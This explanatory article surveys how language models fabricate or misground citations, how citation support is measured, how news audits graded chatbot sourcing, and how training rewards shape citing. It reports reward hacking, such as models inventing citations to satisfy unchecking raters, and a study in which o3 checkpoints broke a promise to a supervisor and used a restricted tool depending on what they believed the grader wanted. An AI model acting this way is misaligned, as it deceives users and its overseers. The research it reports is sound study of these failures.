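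The preference model chose the final release 86% of the time. Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. OLMo's base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the final release 1.31, so in most pairs the preference model was comparing an answer with citations to one without. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, it chose the final release 51.6% of the time, counting ties as half. All but 48 of these pairs were ties, so the test provides little evidence about whether plausible names and formatting matter.

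A reward that counted citations would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, even if the fabrications were unconvincing. But these checkpoints weren't trained with Naboulsi's preference model. The preferences used to train OLMo and Tülu may have favoured citations, ignored them, or counted a long list against an answer, as the researchers who voted on scientific answers did.

### Obedience or reward hacking?

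Post-trained models follow instructions more reliably than base models. A model that obeys a request for two citations but has no way of looking them up will invent some, even if no reward ever favoured an invented citation. Naboulsi accepts that this could explain his main result. It also fits the effect of permitting uncertainty, since models followed that instruction too.

Both explanations can be true at once. Developers reward models for following instructions, and a rater who sees the two requested citations in an answer may count the instruction as followed without checking that they exist. The model would then be hacking the reward by obeying the instruction. If the rater had looked up both citations, the model could have learned from the same request to say that it knew only one.

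Both accounts require missing knowledge, because a model that could recall every reference would not need to invent any. Missing knowledge is why a base model's citations are already so poor, and Kalai and colleagues explain statistically why some error is unavoidable in such models. The remaining dispute is over why a model that lacks a reference writes one anyway. Comparing stages of training can't settle this, because the data, the training method and how closely the model follows instructions all change from one stage to the next.

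### An experiment that varies only the reward

Naboulsi says the natural next study is an experiment on the reward itself. Researchers could take one model after imitation training, make several copies, and train each on the same questions, with the same method and for the same number of steps, varying only the reward for citations. This table shows one possible design. The last column gives the average gain in reward from adding a citation that has a 30% chance of being real.

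| Copy | What a citation earns | Average gain from a doubtful citation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 1 point, real or invented | 1 |
| Checked, no penalty | 1 point if real, 0 if invented | 0.3 |
| Checked, with a penalty | 1 point if real, −3 if invented | −1.8 |
| Citations ignored | 0 points | 0 |

The second copy is there because checking citations without penalizing fake ones still rewards guessing, as ordinary tests do. With the 3-point penalty, adding a citation raises the expected reward only when the model's confidence that the citation is real exceeds 75%. The tests Kalai and colleagues propose have the same trade-off.

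All four copies would start with the same knowledge and ability to follow instructions. If the unchecked copy invented many more citations than the copy whose reward ignored citations, the reward would be the likely cause. If all four became worse by the same amount, something else about the extra training would be responsible. If none changed, this reward would not be enough to teach a model to invent citations, at least a model of that kind.

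A penalized copy might stop citing, as most of Naboulsi's base models did, so researchers would have to report invented citations both per answer and per citation, along with the number of real ones. They would also need a different checker for the final test, because a model can learn which errors its training checker misses. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

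Giving a model a fixed number of points for each citation would show what a reward can do, but not what ordinary preference training does. To learn that, researchers would need two groups of raters to choose between the same pairs of answers. One group would see only the answers, and the other would also see whether each cited work exists and what it contains. Comparing copies of a model trained on each group's choices would show how much fabrication comes from raters who don't check citations.

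### Models that try to please their grader

Evidence from other tasks suggests that reinforcement learning can make models pursue whatever they believe earns a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They changed what the models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, without changing the reward itself.

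The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the roles were reversed. Each copy was then given a programming task that it couldn't finish without a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
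|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Its 87% rate was also close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if finishing the task was what counted.

None of the tests involved citations, and the released version of o3 also had safety training. A model also doesn't need to think about its grader to fabricate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work on OpenAI's alignment blog, notes that a model can exploit a reward through a narrow habit, without reasoning about how it is scored. Adding references to every answer could be such a habit.

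The same method could test whether a model invents references because it expects to be rewarded for them. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders look up every reference and another copy that graders only count them, then ask both the same questions without a search tool. If the first copy invented far fewer references, its fabrication would depend on what it expected to be rewarded for. If both invented equally many, habit or missing knowledge would be the better explanation. Either result would help explain why a trained model keeps fabricating, but researchers would still need the experiment on rewards to show how the fabrication began.

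## How is it measured whether a source supports a claim?

Finding misgrounded citations, which Naboulsi's experiment didn't count, requires opening each source and comparing it with the sentence that cites it. Researchers now have a fairly standard method for this, which first used human readers and later replaced them with AI models. The scores need careful reading because two tests can use the same name for different measures.

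### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims and decide which of them need a source.
2. Match each citation to its document and fetch the document.
3. Read the document, or the passage the citation points to.
4. Judge whether it supports the claim.

The score depends on how an answer is divided into claims. If a sentence contains three facts and its source confirms two, the sentence fails when graded as a whole but scores two-thirds when each fact is graded separately. Dividing too finely also causes problems. In Wallat and colleagues' example, "The Emperor Penguin [0] is the tallest [0] or biggest penguin in the world", the second citation belongs to the single word "tallest". No document can support one word, so the grader has to work out the full claim behind it.

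In the second step, the grader has to decide how to count pages that won't load. Suppose a report has 100 citations. Ten of the addresses are made up, and 80 of the other 90 pages support their claims. If made-up addresses count as failures, the score is 80%. If the grader drops them, the score rises to 89%, and the report isn't penalized for the fabrications. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* points out that tests of research agents have measured the quality of reports and the support for their claims without checking that the cited addresses exist.

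Counts of fabricated references stop after the second step. Such existence checks miss every misgrounded citation.

### "According to the source"

Graders need a rule for the fourth step. The best-known one is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues' *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021; journal version 2023). A statement meets this standard if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to this source, [statement]."

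Human graders apply the standard in two stages. They first decide whether they can understand the statement, given the conversation before it. For example, "It fell by half in the second group" fails if nothing shows what "it" is. They compare the statement with the source only if its meaning is clear. Rashkin and colleagues tested the method on summaries, descriptions of tables, and answers in conversations.

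The AIS standard deliberately doesn't test whether a claim is true, so the claim about bees that Google's AI Overview took from an April Fool's article would pass. It also requires an identified source, so a claim backed only by "studies show" can't pass.

### Recall and precision on one answer

Human grading is slow, and in 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues automated it in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has a model answer questions using a collection of passages, which it cites by number. A second model then judges whether each sentence in the answer follows from the passages it cites. On one set of open-ended questions, even the best systems of the time failed to fully support about half of their sentences.

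ALCE made two scores standard. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statement. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) still credits ALCE for both.

The following answer has four sentences and five citations. As before, the tea, the trial and the researchers are made up.

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain |
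|---|---|
| "Two cups of fennel tea a day halve migraine attacks [1][2]." | [1] is Marsh's trial, which reports this. [2] is a guide to brewing tea and doesn't mention migraine. |
| "The trial followed 240 people for six months [1][3]." | [1] gives the number of people. [3], an entry in a trial register, gives the duration. |
| "Side effects are rare in people with migraine [4]." | [4] is Dahl's article, which found few side effects in people with stomach cramps. |
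| "Many neurologists now recommend the tea." | No citation. |

The first two sentences have full support. The third doesn't, because Dahl studied other patients, and the fourth cites nothing. Recall is therefore 2/4, or 50%.

To measure precision, ALCE counts a citation as useless if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence just as well without it. The brewing guide is useless by this definition. Neither source for the second sentence is enough alone, but removing either one leaves part of the sentence unsupported, so both count. The citation of Dahl doesn't count because its sentence lacks support. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%.

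Using both scores makes it harder to cheat. If the chatbot attached all four documents to every sentence, recall would stay at 50%, since none of them supports the last two sentences, but precision would fall to 3/16, or 19%. The chatbot could still raise both scores by writing less. An answer consisting of only the first sentence and Marsh's trial would score 100% on both, though it would contain less information. This is why ALCE also scores whether the answer is correct and well written.

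### The same name for a looser test

Other tests apply these terms less strictly. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which is mainly about training research agents, instructs its AI judge to measure precision by rating each cited passage "relevant" if it supports some key points of the statement and "irrelevant" if the two are almost unrelated. Dahl's article would probably pass, because it does say that the tea has few side effects. The fennel answer would then have a precision of 80%. The report that turned a 5% drop in headaches into a 50% drop could pass too, since the drug, the headaches and the direction of the change all match.

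The score depends just as much on how a test treats sentences without citations. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge decides whether such a sentence needs a citation, and if it does, the sentence scores zero on recall. Claims that need one include numbers, comparisons and attributions, so the sentence about neurologists would count against the answer. A test that skipped uncited sentences would give a recall of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

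This answer has a precision of 60% or 80% and a recall of 50% or 67%, depending on the rules. Checking only whether the sources exist would give it 100%. A reader who sees only "80% citation accuracy" can't tell which rules produced the figure.

The judge can also be wrong. Suppose 90% of an agent's citations support their claims, and the judge rejects 10% of the good citations and accepts 20% of the bad ones. The measured support rate will be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%. If the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, it will still rank the agents correctly, but it may make more errors on technical sources or long documents. The judge's size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to accuracy, since *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* cites small, specialized checking models that match large judges at a fraction of the cost.

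### Four search engines in 2023

The first large audit of AI search used human graders. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision).

Engines whose answers people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. This is probably because answers copied closely from sources are easy to support, but they are pleasant to read only when the sources happen to answer the question. An engine that writes more freely can give a smoother answer, but finding sources that support it is then harder.

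Four engines are too few to establish a general trade-off, and they differed in many other ways. The finding still shows that a company couldn't have relied on user ratings to tell which of these engines cited well. All four have since closed or changed greatly, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Medical answers

Kevin Wu and colleagues applied the same steps to medicine with an automated test called SourceCheckup. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025) reports that about 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

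The two figures for GPT-4o describe the same answers, so the model can look much better or worse depending on which one a headline uses. They also suggest that the errors cluster. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. Slightly more than half actually were. Some questions probably led to several unsupported statements, for example because the search had found no suitable page, while others led to none.

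A patient who reads one answer cares more about the figure for responses. But longer responses are more likely to fail because they contain more statements, so this figure shouldn't be used to compare models whose answers differ in length.

### Research agents

A deep-research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with dozens of sources. Grading the report is difficult because there is no single right one. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with simpler search tasks, where a program can compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, allowing for different spellings or formats.

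For reports, that paper follows DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks. One part of the grading covers breadth, insight and whether the report follows the instructions. Another measures citation accuracy, the percentage of citations whose source supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

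Citation accuracy is a form of precision, so claims without a citation don't lower it. A report with 78 good citations out of 100 scores lower than one with 19 out of 20, although the first gives readers about four times as many supported claims. The 94% therefore doesn't mean that 94% of the claims in Claude's reports had support.

DRACO is a newer test of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity. The best system scored 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy, its two weakest areas. DRACO awards and deducts points according to a list of criteria for each task, so 65% is a share of points, not of citations. It therefore doesn't contradict the 94%, and comparing the two numbers can't show whether agents have become better or worse.

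The rubrics for medicine and law contain the most penalties. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* treats this as consistent with its finding that such subjects are the most vulnerable. But the penalties are listed before any agent makes a mistake, so their number may only reflect the graders' view that errors in these subjects do more harm.

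A score for the finished report also doesn't show where an error began. In these systems, several agents usually pass work to one another. If one misreads a web page and another copies its note accurately into the report, the citation is wrong even though the second agent made no mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore measures each agent separately. It tests three open-source systems, from Nvidia, ModelScope and an individual developer, on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. For every task, it samples up to ten sentences from each agent, discards those that need no citation, and checks the rest.

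That gives about 200 sampled sentences per agent. If an agent makes mistakes in a fifth of them, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, assuming the sentences are independent. The actual margin is larger because sentences from the same task tend to share the same faults. The method can identify an agent that is much worse than the others, but it can't rank agents that have similar error rates.

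Live web search adds another difficulty because pages change between tests. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* avoids this by using a frozen collection of documents and a fixed search program. This makes the scores reproducible, but it leaves out the dead links and junk pages that an agent encounters on the real web.

### What journalists found in the newsroom audit

The automatic tests measure only whether a source supports a claim. Journalists who audit AI answers also judge whether the source was a sensible choice. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists at 22 organizations in 18 countries grade 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from free versions of four chatbots in late May and early June 2025.

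| Chatbot | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |
| All four | 31% |

"Sourcing problem" covers claims that the cited page doesn't support, missing sources, and wrong or unverifiable statements about sources. The 31% is therefore not a rate of misgrounded citations, and subtracting it from 100% doesn't give citation precision.

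Many of the examples were misgrounded, though. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, many of the figures in its answer appeared in neither of the sources it cited. Finnish journalists called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research but don't support the claims. Perplexity made a more unusual error when a Georgian broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not.

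Of the answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in those quotes. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity attributed a statement to a city council spokesperson, but the BBC couldn't find the statement in the cited article or anywhere else.

The audit has some weaknesses as a measurement. The journalists graded answers about their own employers' coverage, and some of those employers are in dispute with AI companies. Canada's CBC, for instance, is among the media organizations suing OpenAI. The graders also may not have been equally strict, since the share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one organization to 51% at another. The BBC and EBU acknowledge that differences in grading probably explain part of the variation in the results.

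In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37%. Chance would not easily produce a drop this large in samples of 362 and 237 answers, so the chatbots probably did improve within a few months.

More than a year of new models has followed the audit, but the EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in a large international survey were using chatbots for news. The audit's figures show what can go wrong and how to look for it, but they are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots make mistakes.

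### Supported by a bad source

A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. When Czech journalists asked why President Zelensky doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both drew on a website that, according to the Czech broadcaster, the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without saying it was satire. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports.

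A support check would pass a propaganda site or a joke if the page contained the claim. It would even favour such a page over a careful article that hedged, because the page often states the claim more plainly. Chatbots still draw on propaganda. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covers findings from this September by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders.

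Whether a source is reliable is harder to judge automatically than whether it supports a claim, partly because reliability depends on the claim. The Kremlin's website is a good source for what the Russian government says. A Belgian journalist objected when Gemini relied on that website and a Russian embassy's to explain how long Vladimir Putin had been president. The sites had the facts but didn't mention that two constitutional changes had allowed Putin to stay in office.

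### Attributions that leave nothing to check

Gemini's 72% came mostly from a different fault. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it made wrong or unverifiable statements about its sources in 54%. Typically, it wrote a phrase such as "according to CBC News" but linked to another organization or gave no link. No other chatbot made such statements in more than 4% of its answers.

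Such phrases are only slightly better than "studies show". They name an institution but no article, so a reader who finds nothing on CBC's website can't be sure that CBC never published the claim. They also make a claim seem to have a real broadcaster's backing. Gemini once wrote that critics "including SVT" accused Hungary's prime minister of undermining democracy, but SVT, a Swedish broadcaster that is supposed to be impartial, had made no such criticism.

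The journalists' prompts may have caused some of this. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have tried to comply by naming the broadcaster without finding an article. Similarly, when asked for two citations, Naboulsi's models invented them. People who ask about the news without such a request might see the phrase less often.

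A vague attribution gives no reference to look up, so it can't be detected by an existence check or by citation precision. Citation recall can detect it, but only if the grader decides that the sentence needs a citation, as the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* should. The toolkit that the BBC and EBU published alongside the audit puts vague attributions in their own category, separate from invented links.

| Fault | Existence check | Precision | Recall | Review by a journalist |
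|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Catches it | Only if a missing source counts as a failure | Only if a missing source counts as a failure | Can catch it |
| Misgrounded citation | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it unless another cited source supports the claim | Can catch it |
| Real support from an unreliable source | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Vague attribution | Misses it | Misses it | Only if the sentence counts as needing a citation | Can catch it |
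| Unfaithful citation | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A high precision score doesn't show that an answer's most important claim is cited. Wallat and colleagues describe a model that was asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. It wrote that "in the novel [0, 4] the choice [0, 3, 4], Gabby is in a coma for three months". The model attached five citations to the word "novel" and the title, which the reader already knew, and none to the three months. If those five are accurate, precision is 100%, even though the only fact the question asked for has no source.

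### Did the model use the source?

An unfaithful citation looks just like a faithful one, and the terminology also obscures the difference. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, for example, discusses precision and recall under the heading "citation faithfulness", although these metrics measure only whether a source supports a claim.

Wallat and colleagues require that a source causally affected the statement as well as supports it, and they derive two tests from this. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should too.

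Their experiment used the second test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents. Like Khan and Bhuyan later, they planted a few words from an answer in another document and asked the question again. The result depended heavily on which document they chose:

| Document that received the extra words | How often the model then cited it |
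|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These figures cover only the reruns in which the model repeated its earlier statement, which it did 63% to 70% of the time. The abstract overstates the middle figure when it says that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a doctored document in these reruns, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

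The model cited the relevant documents more often than the random ones, so it evidently considered the topic as well as matching words. This makes the high figures harder to interpret, because a passage about the sizes of penguins that ends with "Emperor Penguin" looks a little like evidence that the emperor penguin is the biggest. The model could also have cited the doctored document alongside the one it had really used, since its answers often gave several sources for one phrase.

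Cohere's recommended procedure may have encouraged the behaviour. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes a version with them. By the last step the answer is already worded, so the model can easily finish the task by finding a document that contains the same words.

### How one model decides to cite

Planting text shows that citations change, but not why. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) tried to find out by examining the numbers inside a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it one document with each question, either a relevant one ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or a similar sentence about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it, and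 otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

Right after the answer, the model has to choose between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss ran each question with both documents, copied some of the internal numbers from one run into the other, and measured how far the choice shifted:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

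"Preference" here is how strongly the model favours the bracket over the full stop. If the preference is +4 with the relevant document, −4 with the irrelevant one and 0 after copying, the score is 4/8, or 0.5, so the copied numbers account for half of the difference.

One of the strongest effects came from the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the numbers at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model apparently marks a name in the question when the same name appeared in the document, which later makes a citation more likely. Many other parts of the network also contribute. Disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite, while restoring just one typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

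The numbers at the answer, "Kampala", mattered but weren't among the strongest influences. One would expect them to be decisive if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that a citation can come from a process running alongside the one that produces the answer.

The experiment supports the first half of this better than the second. The two documents differed mainly in subject, so a matching name was an excellent guide to relevance, and a careful human would have used it too. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. Van Dort and Heuss also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, as they acknowledge, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The experiment used one small model reading one document at a time,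 which may not resemble a commercial system reading dozens.

They could still control the behaviour. When they made the parts that favour citing 20% stronger, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out. When they weakened the parts that citing depends on, 9 of 13 unwarranted citations disappeared. On the full set of questions, however, strengthening the parts that favour citing increased correct citations but also slightly increased unwarranted ones.

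This control had limited effect on 6,808 harder questions that required combining several documents. The unmodified model cited exactly the right documents 0.1% of the time, and amplification raised this to only 2.4%. Some of the failures were due to formatting, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a number. But amplification seems mainly to make the model cite more often, and it doesn't ensure that the model used the documents it cites.

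## Can training and system design make citations honest?

Developers can reward a model for citing real sources that support its claims, or they can have software supply the reference so the model can't garble it. Both approaches have reduced invented references in tests. Misgrounded citations, where the source is real but doesn't support the claim, are harder to prevent because a person or another model has to read the source and judge it correctly.

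### Early systems that had to quote

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and copy passages, and the software stored each passage with its page title and web domain. The model then wrote an answer from these passages. Human raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and could see the passages behind each answer. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than researching the subject from scratch.

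A reward model was trained on these comparisons. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers 56% of the time to answers that people wrote using the same browser.

Raters who see only the passages a model has chosen can't tell what it left out. Nakano and colleagues warn that their method for training WebGPT encourages models to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. When asked in a test whether people succeed if they dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT drew on an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. WebGPT's browser didn't allow editing, but a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and training would probably reinforce this if the model did it by chance.

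DeepMind's GopherCite could only quote text that appeared in the retrieved pages. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) enforced this by restricting the model's choice of tokens whenever it was quoting. Without this restriction, about a quarter of its quotations were inexact.

Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. The model always produced an answer, but the system replied "I don't know" instead if the reward model's score for the best answer fell below a threshold. Declining the least certain third of the questions raised the two figures to 90% and 80%.

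The quotations didn't make answers more truthful on a test built around common misconceptions, because a page can support a false claim. Menick and colleagues also found that the model could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. The reward model received the quotation but not the page around it, so it couldn't penalize one that the next paragraph contradicted.

### Taking the cited passage away

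A model can also learn to cite by imitating well-cited answers. LongCite learned from about 45,000 examples with citations generated by commercial AI models. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured LongCite's citation F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. A LongCite model built on Llama 3.1 scored 73.8, compared with 19.7 for the ordinary Llama of the same size.

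Another method trains the model on pairs of right and wrong citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) takes the right ones from Ukraine's register of court decisions and uses a program to corrupt them into wrong ones. According to the paper, telling the two apart is easier than its accuracy figure suggests. Chuang and colleagues similarly made wrong citations by randomly shifting citations to other sentences. Training on those pairs cut citation F1 on one set of questions from 64 to about 42, probably because the random errors were unlike the model's real mistakes.

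Their main method, SelfCite, scores citations without anyone labelling them as right or wrong. It tests whether a statement becomes less likely when the cited passage is missing:

reward = log P(statement, given only the cited passage) − log P(statement, given everything except the cited passage)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.4 when its input contains only the cited passage, and 0.05 when its input contains everything except that passage. The reward is log(0.4/0.05), or about 2.1. If the two probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −2.1, which suggests that the statement came from somewhere else.

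SelfCite generates ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. This raised LongCite's F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the selected citations, then choosing among ten again, raised it to 79.1. The training hardly changed how correct the answers were. Chuang and colleagues report that SelfCite comes close to Anthropic's commercial citation feature for Claude.

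The winning citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn to cite more text instead of better text. When the researchers did not correct for this, precision on one set of questions fell from 77.9 to 62.9. They then padded the losing citations with random nearby sentences until they were about as long as the winning ones, and precision rose to 82.3.

This reward measures whether the model used a passage, so it can also reward a misreading. If a model misreads a trial's 5% as 50%, the trial report still makes the model more likely to write the false sentence, so the citation scores well. The reward can also undervalue a good citation when the model would be likely to write the statement without the cited passage, either because it learned the fact in training or because another passage contains it. The rise in F1, which measures support, suggests that the passages a model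 uses usually support its statements.

### Rewarding real references

What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on what the score measures. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small model on yes-or-no legal questions with a score that counted citations, legal jargon and words without checking them. The average number of citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61. The share of answers that gave a clear yes or no fell from 90% to 11%, apparently because the model ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.

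This is close to the "unchecked" copy in the experiment proposed earlier, but Sahoo and Shenk never looked up the cited cases. Every case name they extracted from one set of answers looked valid, but a well-invented name would too. Their experiment shows that a reward can multiply citations, but it didn't measure how many of the extra ones were false.

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project, did look up the references. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered medical questions from memory, and a program searched two scholarly databases for each work it cited. The score was:

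(real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references scored −1. In a test of 40 questions with four answers each, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, but the number of invented ones fell only from about 990 to about 945, so most of the improvement came from adding real references.

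The model also shifted towards famous papers, which are easier to recall. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained one cited better-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward depended only on whether a paper existed, so an irrelevant real paper scored as well as a relevant one. The share of references with an identifier fell from 54% to 14%, which removed many false identifiers but left readers without the quickest way to check most references.

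Progress stopped after 750 training steps. Without this training, a version of Llama nearly nine times as large invented 68.5% of its references, which suggests that missing knowledge was the main limit. Goyal trained each version only once, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Even at its best, the trained model averaged −1.31, so it would have scored higher by giving no references. It may never have learned to do this, because training can reinforce only responses the model produces. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) adds that GRPO, the training method Goyal used, makes correct responses less likely if they don't appear among the sampled answers. A developer who wants a model to abstain may therefore have to train it on examples of abstaining first.

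Prompting a model to abstain is easier but does less. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test of legal citation from memory, such instructions made some models fabricate less confidently but did not make their citations more correct.

### Rewarding supported claims

An agent that searches the web can read its sources, so invented ones are harder to excuse. Developers often train such agents by rewarding only a correct final answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining the Evidence* that this kind of training made citations worse.

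Their questions each combined about ten facts, and an agent could often guess the answer after checking a few. The researchers therefore added a bonus for the share of these facts that the agent established. A fact counted only if the agent's response named the people or things involved, the cited pages supported the fact, and the fact connected to the final answer. An AI judge made these decisions and agreed with a human reviewer on 95% of 164 facts.

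The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp, a hard search test. The first two columns of figures come from a subset of the test's questions. The last two show the agent's accuracy when it is allowed as much text as in training and when it is allowed twice as much.

| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported, out of 10.1 | Accuracy | Accuracy, double the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
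| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Then a reward for right answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Then the same reward with the citation bonus | 4.3 | 6.6 | 17.9% | 24.8% |

The agent trained only for right answers had learned shortcuts that helped when space was short but not when it had room to investigate. The bonus reversed this pattern but required more searching and reading.

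For a smaller agent, raising the bonus from 30% to 50% of the reward cut accuracy on another test from 50.2% to 42.4%. Giving the bonus for wrong answers too cut accuracy to 40.8%, because the agent could then earn reward by documenting a wrong answer well.

Judging whether a passage supports a claim is slow, but software can instantly check whether an agent retrieved the passage it cites. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined a reward for agents that answer from a fixed collection of passages. The reward already penalized citations to passages that didn't exist, but it sometimes scored an answer just as highly when it cited a real passage the agent had never retrieved. A stronger penalty fixed this. A longer list of penalties worked less well, because changing a citation could trigger one penalty while removing another.

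Liu and colleagues then trained one agent with the stronger penalty and one without it. The first agent scored 2.0 points higher in citation precision and 1.5 points higher in recall. On one of three question sets, they couldn't rule out that its accuracy was more than two points lower. The gains are hard to attribute to the penalty, because it applied in only 18 of 58,368 training attempts and each agent was trained only once.

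The formula that combines support with other goals can also weaken the incentive. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer support agent whose reward was the harmonic mean of precision (here, how much of the answer has support) and coverage (how much of the needed information it contains). The agent still made up too much, so the developers switched to a reward built around

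precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage)

For an answer with a coverage of 0.2, raising precision from 0.5 to 1 increases the reward only from 0.29 to 0.33 under the old formula. Under the new formula, the same improvement doubles the reward from 0.22 to 0.44.

Other rewards still give some credit for citations that don't support their claims. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), citations determine 15% of a research agent's reward, and 40% of that part depends only on whether they point to material the agent found. An agent could earn that 40% by citing real but irrelevant pages. *DEEPRUBRIC* similarly bases 40% of its citation reward on format. Its judge may also rate a claim "fully supported" when the source supports only most of it.

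Developers also have to define fabrication. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) deducts 10 points for a fabricated citation and 5 for a wrong one. It counts a citation as fabricated only if its number is higher than the number of passages supplied, so a model that cites passage 9 when only 8 were supplied loses more points than one that attaches a false claim to passage 3. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deducts points for irrelevant citations to discourage an agent from citing every document it retrieved.

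### How much checking is enough

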